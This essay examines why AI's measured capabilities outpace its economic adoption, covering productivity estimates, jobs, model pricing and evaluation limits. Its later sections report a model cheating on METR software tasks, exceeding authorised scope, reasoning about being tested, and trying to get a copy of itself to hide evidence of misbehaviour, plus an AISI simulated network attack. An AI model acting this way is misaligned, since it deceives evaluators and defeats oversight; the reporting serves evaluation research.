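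Most of these costs are the same whether the firm hands over a little work or a lot. Suppose a bookkeeper spends eight hours a week on reconciliation and an agent would save her half of that. At $60 an hour, that saves $12,000 over 50 working weeks. If connecting the systems, taking legal advice and retraining her cost $30,000, her employer takes two and a half years to recover the money. A firm with 20 such bookkeepers and the same costs takes about six weeks. The smaller firm may do better to wait until its accounting software includes an agent, even if today's models could do the job.

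### When one task holds up the rest

Time saved on one task can also be lost in the next. Peck quotes Brian Elliott, an executive at the workplace consultancy Charter, who says that individuals at almost every company have reported gains that don't show up in the company's results or even their department's. He says AI has made writing code faster, but not working out what to do with the code.

*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, analyses this kind of dependence between tasks. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. An O-ring model multiplies the quality of every task together to get the quality of the product, so one badly done task spoils good work on the others.

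Suppose a payment requires three tasks, and a bookkeeper does each correctly 90% of the time. About 73% of payments then come out right. If AI does one of the tasks perfectly, the figure rises to 81%, and a better model can't raise it further while the other two tasks stay as they are. But if the bookkeeper uses the time she saves to get each of the other two right 95% of the time, the figure rises to 90%. The benefit of automating one task therefore depends heavily on what people do with the time it frees. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, this leads firms to automate several tasks at once instead of one at a time.

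*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the order in which people do tasks. Automating one step is more worthwhile if an AI system can also do the steps next to it, because a person can then check them all as a single block. For example, processing an invoice might involve reading it, matching it to an order and entering it in the books. If each step takes a person four minutes, and checking the AI's work takes three minutes whether it covers one step or all three, then automating one step saves the person only one minute, while automating all three as a block saves nine.

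If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, handing over a single step saves 0.6 minutes (0.9 × 4 − 3). Handing over all three as a block saves about 5.7 minutes because one check replaces three, even though the whole block succeeds only 73% of the time. At 60% accuracy per step, neither arrangement saves any time. Improving the model's accuracy per step from 50% to 60% would therefore save this firm no time, while improving it from 80% to 90% would save an extra 2.6 minutes per invoice.

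Both a threshold like this and the work of reorganising around a new technology can delay its gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe the second delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend time on new routines, training and data. The accounts mostly don't record this investment as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. If two of a firm's ten bookkeepers spend a year rebuilding how it handles invoices, measured output per bookkeeper falls by a fifth that year, even if the project is worthwhile.

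### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents how a bottleneck formed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

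The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes lasting differences between people, which matters because the early adopters were already much more productive than the rest.

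The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output barely changed when the target was announced, rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. With strict controls for anything that affected everyone in a given month, the gain was about 1.5 times. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

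Reviewers could not keep up as each one's load doubled, and they increasingly approved pull requests without comment. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more pull requests than people were.

The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had added little, or the automatic reviews were good enough. Any damage may also take longer to appear than the study could observe, for example if nobody understands the new code well when it needs changing in two years. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers may skim or skip reviews and let problems build up. It also reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while other practitioners insist that a person remain accountable at every step.

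He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. And the number of pull requests becomes less informative once everyone is trying to raise it.

The company doubled its output partly because it could let software do the reviewing. An accounting firm whose partner must sign each audit has less freedom to do this. If the partner can carefully read 20 audit files a month and an agent prepares 40, half of them will have to wait for her review.

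### Who or what is to blame?

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, thinks people haven't learned what to ask AI for. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports his view that workers give AI tasks that are either too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. His view is somewhat at odds with a study of ChatGPT conversations that he and colleagues published five months earlier, which found a good deal of economic value in asking questions.

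The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), blames the product. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He thinks OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" is a way for the company to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want to use regularly.

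In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this delay is normal because people and institutions take a long time to adapt to any general technology, however quickly it improves. Some historical evidence supports them. Peck notes that electricity took decades to transform factories. He and colleagues cite research finding that the large investments in computers between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, built new skills and let more people make decisions.

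Naam's figures and Epoch's trial suggest another answer, that AI can do less of this work than its benchmark scores imply. Kapoor is sympathetic to this answer too. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

Some of these people have something to sell, including OpenAI and the consultants, who earn money from the transformations they say firms need. Hornby told Peck that the need for change was a "massive creator of demand" for his industry. They may still be right, but surveys of executives and consultants can't show whether firms need to transform themselves.

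An experiment could provide better evidence. Suppose a firm has bookkeepers in 40 offices, all with access to the same AI model. Ten offices change nothing. Ten get lessons in choosing and describing tasks. Ten get a better product, already connected to the accounts, but no lessons. In the last ten, the firm rewrites procedures, decides who is responsible for mistakes and lets staff change how they divide the work.

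If use rises in the offices with lessons and is still higher six months later, that would support Chatterji. A lasting rise in the offices with the better product would support Evans. If use rises only in the last group, and slowly, the obstacle is the organisation, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If people in all three groups try the agent but go back to working by hand because they keep finding mistakes, the model isn't good enough yet. The firm would have to record accuracy and checking time as well as use, since staff who have just had lessons may use the agent out of politeness.

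For now, the software company's records offer some hints. Developers gained more as they used AI more, which fits Chatterji's explanation, but their tools also improved as they became more practiced. The gains were large in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. This seems to reflect the effort of adapting old systems, but models may also be worse at old, tangled code. Chatterji and his colleagues could not separate the effects of the three generations of Claude models that Anthropic released during the study, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from better models.

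The explanations can also all be true, each for different users. Evans's explanation fits a free ChatGPT user who can't think of a second question, but not a bank that halts a working agent because of liability. Lessons in writing prompts wouldn't help the bank.

### How fast is this changing?

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, so this calculation illustrates the current pace and is only a rough guide to 2031.

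The McKinsey survey that TechTarget cites found that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a different mix of businesses, covering firms of all sizes, most of them small, and giving a plumber with two employees the same weight as a bank. Small firms also have fewer hours of work over which to spread the cost of starting to use AI.

Agents have spread much faster in software work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing before June 2025 to about 90% in April 2026, most steeply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Programmers face fewer of the obstacles that slow adoption at a bank or a pharmacy. Their work is already digital, tests can check much of it, and they can usually undo a bad change.

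AI companies may be changing faster still, but outsiders can't verify this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

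If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows more than fourfold in eight months, the time the Census share took to rise from 18% to 22%. The adoption gap can therefore widen even as more firms adopt AI, at least for work that resembles METR's tasks. The Census share also does not measure changes inside firms that already use AI. The software company's developers were using AI tools by February 2025, so it would have counted as one AI-using firm both before and after AI began writing most of its code.

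## What does the gap mean for productivity, jobs and AI investment?

AI can raise an economy's output only through the work people give it, so the adoption gap limits the gain however capable the models are. Economists usually estimate the gain with a short formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's work affected × average saving on that work.

If entering invoices makes up 5% of a firm's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the firm's costs fall by 1%, and the same people and equipment can produce about 1% more. This calculation is a version of *Hulten's theorem*. It gives the rise in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

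### Two estimates, sixteen times apart

The best-known low estimate of AI's productivity gains comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He starts with tasks AI could help with, which account for about 20% of the economy's work, and expects AI to be worth using on only 23% of them within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Adhikari's *The AI Productivity Gap* (2026) explains that Acemoglu estimates the saving on these tasks by averaging two early experiments. In one, writers finished about 40% faster with AI, and in the other, call-centre staff resolved 14% more issues per hour. The average saving is 27% of labour time, or 14.4% of total cost if labour is about 53% of that cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

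The forecast includes an adoption gap because it assumes firms will use AI on only 23% of the tasks it could help with. If they used it on all of those tasks, with the same saving per task, the gain would be 2.9% over ten years. That is more than four times the forecast gain, but still under 0.3% a year.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a far higher estimate, based on 100,000 conversations from Claude's chat plans. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and using Claude saved about 80% of the time. Anthropic weighted the tasks by their share of US wages and assumed that within ten years everyone would use AI for every kind of task in the sample, with no change in the models. On these assumptions, labour productivity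 would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.08%. The gain in total factor productivity comes to 10.8% over ten years, 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

Anthropic's headline figures imply that its sample covers about 11% of the economy's work. With that number, the sixteenfold difference splits into four parts.

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
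| Time saved on that work | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Gain credited per unit of time saved | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Weight given to labour | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.8% | 16 |

Coverage accounts for a factor of 2.4. The other three rows, which together make up the saving per task, account for a factor of nearly 7.

The third row reflects a difference in method. Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 12 saves 80% of the time and lets a worker do five such tasks in an hour. Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of that fivefold speed-up, 1.61, which is twice the 0.8 that Acemoglu's simpler formula would give. The logarithm is correct if firms want so much more of the cheaper work that its share of their wage spending stays the same. But a firm that receives a fixed number of invoices doesn't need five times as much invoice entry. If nobody wanted more of the work, Anthropic's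 figures would imply a rise in output per hour of about 10% over the decade instead of 18%.

Adhikari attributes the whole difference between the two estimates to the saving per task, because he puts coverage at 18% to 20% of wages in both. His explanation leaves out Acemoglu's 23% filter. It also doesn't fit Anthropic's total, because 18% coverage and the ninefold speed-ups he quotes would add about 4% a year.

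### Can the saving really be 80%?

Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This gives some support to Claude's estimates of how long work takes without AI, but not to its estimates of how long it takes with AI. Claude has no information about what happens after a conversation ends, when the user may spend half an hour correcting the result. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 26% and 14%, or even a loss of time.

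Figures on working hours allow another rough check on the 80% saving. An October 2026 column in The National cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. If each of those hours replaced five hours of work, as an 80% saving implies, 100 hours would produce what used to take about 123. That would be a 23% jump in output per hour, yet US labour productivity has grown by only about 1.8% a year since 2019. With Acemoglu's 27% saving, the jump would be about 2%, which could easily go unnoticed in the statistics. Some of those hours may have gone on extra work people would otherwise have skipped, and AI may have played only a small part in others. Even so, 80% can't be the typical saving on work that somebody had to do anyway.

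Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) corrected the first estimate for reliability two months later in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on that task, again as judged by Claude. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chat conversations and 1.0 for API use. They also tried assuming that tasks within a job depend on one another, so that a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. With both corrections, the estimate fell to 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for the API.

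Their correction removes the gain from failed tasks but doesn't count the time those failures waste. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with Claude, and Claude fails a third of the time. If the user redoes the failed tasks by hand, the average time per task is 32 minutes, which is less than a twofold speed-up. If every task were like this, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7 instead of 1.2, before counting any time spent checking.

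The choice of which rare tasks to include matters even more. Appel and colleagues counted tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting tasks that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. The same conversations can therefore support very different views of AI's economic importance, so evidence of actual results is more useful.

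### More code, but not more users

Software is a good place to look for results because programmers have given AI so much of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common.

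The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes to a program, by 180%. Developers worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

The figures for commits and releases don't cover the same tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the economists didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases. The difference is still very large.

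Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that comes after the code, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. At this elasticity, if code and human effort had equal weight in a product, doubling the code alone would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

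The study also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. Agents may be more valuable there because users are already waiting for the software.

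### Why profits are a poor measure

Eighty percent of employees feel more productive from AI, but only 37% of organisations report any effect on operating profit, according to Loran (2026) in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*. The figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, whose 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Agents were most often used at scale in IT, but only 12% of respondents said their organisations did this, and 3% said so for manufacturing. McKinsey's own report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), shows that 40% of organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

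Loran concludes that nearly two thirds of organisations have realised none of the value their employees feel. She may be right about many of them, but the profit figure doesn't show it. If AI saves two competing accounting firms $500 on every audit, and competition makes both cut their fees by $500, their profits stay the same even though productivity has risen and their customers pay less. It is also hard to tell from the 37% how much firms have gained, because it includes firms with very small effects and depends on respondents knowing what caused a change in profit.

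Firms miss out on some of the savings from AI because employees have reasons to hide them. Loran, who advises company boards, says an employee who reports how much time AI saves her may feel she is making the case for her own redundancy. Managers have similar reasons to resist change. When Loran worked at the drinks company Diageo, data showed where advertising money would work best, but moving it would have changed which country managers earned their bonuses.

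### Jobs so far

If AI were replacing many workers, unemployment should have risen more in the occupations where people use it most. Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory tested this with the US government's monthly household survey. They compared how unemployment changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and for the 30% with none. It rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

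This result rules out a large rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but not a modest one. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment among these workers was around 3%, so their method would detect a doubling but could easily miss an increase to 3.5%.

Anthropic found weak evidence of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25. The rate at which they started jobs in occupations exposed to AI was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate for unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. The drop is barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop among workers over 25. According to TechInformed, Anthropic later corrected the chart of these results because the labels for the two groups were swapped, so early readers may have drawn the opposite conclusion.

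*Canaries in the coal mine?* (2025), an earlier study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment had fallen by 6% to 16% among workers of the same age in exposed occupations. They attributed the fall mainly to slower hiring. The agreement between the two datasets makes the finding more convincing, though both results have other possible explanations. Massenkoff and McCrory mention that young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. An unrelated slump in technology hiring would also produce a similar pattern, since programmers are among the most exposed workers.

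AI may change the tasks in people's jobs before it changes the number of jobs. Appel and colleagues estimate that the tasks people bring to Claude require 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Taking these tasks away would leave many jobs less skilled. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan complicated trips but would still print tickets. Some jobs would become more skilled, such as property management, which would lose its record-keeping but still involve negotiation. A theory they draw on predicts that wages fall and employment rises when the remaining work needs less expertise, and that the opposite happens when it needs more. They acknowledge that years of schooling measure expertise only roughly. An electrician, for example, can have a lot of expertise without many years of schooling.

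### Why small effects can become large

The same dependence between tasks that limits gains today could make later gains much larger. In the equal-weights example, doubling the code raised output by 21%. If AI later doubled what people achieve in the remaining stages too, output would rise by a further 65%. Someone who measured only the first gain would badly underestimate the second.

The productivity estimates also assume that AI does not improve. Acemoglu's estimate uses savings from experiments in 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic's uses savings from conversations in 2025. Both count savings on tasks that people already do, so they leave out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than those savings.

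Users improve too. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful answer. Part of this difference may exist because people who got poor answers stopped using Claude. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas first wrote that gains on individual tasks weren't yet visible in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, which he took as a sign of gains from AI but not as conclusive evidence.

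If a job's remaining tasks require someone to be physically present or legally responsible, better models may add very little to growth for a long time. Today's small effects are consistent with both that outcome and a sudden acceleration.

### Who will pay for the frontier?

AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their next models, and customers have to pay for this. If cheap models can handle ordinary work, the extra revenue must come from hard tasks such as programming and research.

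A programming job in which an agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $15 at list prices with GPT-6 Astra. The same job costs about $1.68 with Meta's Muse Spark, whose prices Big Technology gives as $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. One such job on Astra brings in as much revenue as a thousand email summaries, so OpenAI could lose nearly all the summaries to cheaper models without much harm, as long as it kept the programmers.

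The premium programmers will pay for a frontier model depends on how far cheaper models lag behind it. Suppose a failed job costs a firm eight hours of work at $60 an hour, or $480. If Astra succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper model 60%, Astra's advantage is worth $144 per job, far more than the $13.32 difference in price. If the cheaper model improves to 89%, the advantage falls to $4.80 and the firm should switch, even though Astra is as good as before. The maker of a frontier model has to recover its training costs before cheaper models catch up, or keep finding harder tasks that only its models can do.

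Big Technology argues that the premium for frontier models is already under pressure. Its author had expected Meta's personal agent, Muse, to fail, partly because Meta built it on models below the frontier, but found that it worked quite well. Muse had fewer than a million daily users, so it is better evidence about the models than about the market. Kharazian of Ramp told the newsletter that "the revenue growth path for OpenAI and Anthropic has weakened due to competition", mainly from other American models. That describes slower growth than expected, not falling revenue. In Ramp's later figures, frontier models made up nearly 70% of spending in October, which suggests that many customers still find the premium worth paying.

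Large productivity gains wouldn't necessarily mean good returns for AI investors. Anthropic estimated that the work done in the median conversation in its November 2025 sample would have cost $54 in professional labour. If competition pushes the price of that conversation down to a few cents, the user keeps almost all of the benefit. A forecast of 1.8% extra growth a year could therefore be correct even if the companies that made the growth possible earn poor returns.

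The adoption gap also delays revenue. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents today, and by then the chips a company bought to earn it will be old. Price cuts can't easily bring the revenue forward, because API demand seems to rise only about in proportion to the cut, which leaves revenue about the same. Investors who expect unused capability to turn into demand may be right but underestimate how long it will take.

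### Would slower development cost firms much?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for deliberately slowing the improvement of AI so that safety research and independent evaluation could catch up. The National adds a business case, arguing that most companies are far from fully using the AI capabilities they already have, so slower progress would do them little harm and give them time to reorganise. Part of its evidence is that most organisations use AI somewhere but few use agents widely.

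This argument is persuasive in the case of a firm held back by messy data or uncertain liability, since a better model would solve neither problem. It is less persuasive in the case of a firm that tried an agent on its accounts and gave up because of the mistakes. That firm also leaves existing capabilities unused, but a more reliable model would help it.

The column also relies on a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, and it attributes the delay to organisational bottlenecks. But the programmers were working on open-source code they knew very well, so company procedures can hardly explain the result. The tools have also changed since then. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects of AI tools on developers' activity follow the timing of major model launches, which suggests that some users benefit from new models almost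 immediately.

People who give AI long tasks would lose the most if AI progress slowed. In Appel and colleagues' API data, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Customers choose which tasks to send, so the true drop could be steeper. If the models stopped improving, a software company that hands over whole projects would notice within months, but a law firm that uses Claude to tidy letters might never notice.

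The economy could therefore lose a good deal from a pause even if most firms lost nothing. Suppose an economy has 100 firms of equal size, and the next generation of models would raise output by 10% at five of them and not at all at the other 95. A pause would forgo a 0.5% gain in total output, nearly as much as Acemoglu expects from AI in ten years. The other 95 firms could also lose out if they use software or medicines that the five make.

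The National also expects that a slowdown wouldn't stall the AI economy that stock markets now depend on. That is doubtful if only frontier development slows. Cheaper models would keep catching up, and the premium for the best ones would shrink, as in the example where Astra's advantage fell to $4.80. Most business customers would welcome the lower prices, but companies that had borrowed or raised money to build frontier models would have trouble earning it back.

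A pause in training also leaves every released model in use. During it, an accounting firm could connect an agent to its ledgers, and a fraudster could set up the same agent to imitate suppliers' invoices. The fraudster needs no legal approval and loses little when an attempt fails, so criminals may close the adoption gap faster than accountants do. Better harnesses could also make released models more capable, and so more dangerous, without further training. The pause would help against harms that require a stronger model than any yet built, and give evaluators more time with the current ones. To reduce the misuse of existing models, companies would have to restrict or withdraw them, which they can do on their own servers but not with open models that people have already downloaded.

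## Does everyday use show what a system can do?

Everyday use sets a lower bound on what an AI model can do. If a model reviews a lease well, it can review at least that lease. But use sets no upper bound, because the model may also be able to do tasks that nobody has tried. People often judge a model by what most of its customers do with it, so one that mainly shortens emails can look modest and harmless even if it can do much more.

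### What a million harmless emails show

Suppose a company has checked a million email summaries from one model and found no harmful ones. Write *p* for the chance that a summary is harmful, and assume that this chance is the same for each summary and that the summaries are independent. The chance of finding no harmful summary among *n* is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

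(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to *e*^(−*np*). Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a million summaries are all harmless, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of three in a million on the rate of harmful ones. A mail company that summarises ten million emails a day could still produce 30 harmful summaries a day, consistent with that evidence.

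Even this bound may be too low. If the company's check catches only half of the harmful summaries, the bound doubles to six in a million. The emails may also be less independent than they look. If they come from 1,000 customers, and the model goes wrong only when a customer's standing instructions contain some unusual phrase, the company has in effect tested only 1,000 cases, and the bound rises to three in 1,000.

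A bigger problem arises when the company applies the bound to a different job. Suppose it puts the same model in a harness, gives it network access and lets it run for hours. The model now reads files from strangers, receives error messages and can delete a database. The company has no trials of this kind, so *n* is zero and (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 whatever *p* is, which means that any rate of harm from 0% to 100% fits the evidence equally well.

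### A simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured an ability that office use would never reveal. It built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that shortened the office manager's email, averaged 16 steps.

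AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, enough for about 90,000 of the email summaries priced earlier. An office worker would have no reason to set up anything like this.

The simulation was easier than many real attacks because it had no defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

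A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

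Ten attempts are also too few to rule an ability out. If a model fails all ten, the exact version of the calculation above still allows a success rate of up to 26%. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, but its true success rate might still be one in five.

A 30% success rate is also more useful to some people than to others. A bookkeeper could hardly use an agent that reconciled the accounts correctly three times in ten. An attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences. On a defended network, though, the first failure might alert somebody.

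### One model, two scores

Tests are better than usage records at finding a model's limits, but their results depend on how testers draw out its abilities. This made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra from the same day. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write as it plays. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

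Extra computing effort doesn't explain the difference. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.0% even at low reasoning effort, well above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 versus $26,098. When it had only its notes, the model seems to have wasted a lot of effort working things out again.

OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, the company was puzzled because, by its account, the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that after staff turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six levels of one game. No frontier model had got past the first level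 of that game with the official harness. A model's achievements elsewhere can therefore reveal that a test score is too low, though not how high it should be.

Mixing up the two harnesses leads to misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, to this mistake. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high. TNW had published the comparison itself.

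ARC Prize now reports both scores because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out what a customer or a criminal could do with OpenAI's features. Neither score shows how well Astra would reconcile accounts. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

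A limit on tokens can also hide a model's ability. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of cyber task the model can complete. With that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. It says the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

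### Eleven hours or 270?

Estimates also depend on how testers treat cheating. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on the software tasks, METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
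| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, cheats on six and honestly solves three of the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester leaves out the six tasks and 90% if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the six it could have solved honestly, since it may have cheated because it was stuck or because cheating was quicker.

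METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

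Interpreting test results also requires assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might hold back an ability or avoid misconduct it would otherwise commit. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this conduct was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

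This makes clean results hard to interpret. In a test of whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. Astra may behave better, but if OpenAI had run 100 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. More attempts wouldn't help if Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test. Records of real use have an advantage here because the customers' requests are real, but they cover only the situations that customers happen to create.

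### Good marks on work nobody can use

Tests can also make a system look more useful than it is. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this by using tasks based on real professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 mostly digital occupations. Tasks might include spreadsheets, drawings or customer emails, and take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

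The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, but this doesn't mean it could do nearly half of a professional's job. OpenAI ran the study and a competitor's model came first, which is slight evidence that the grading didn't favor OpenAI's own models.

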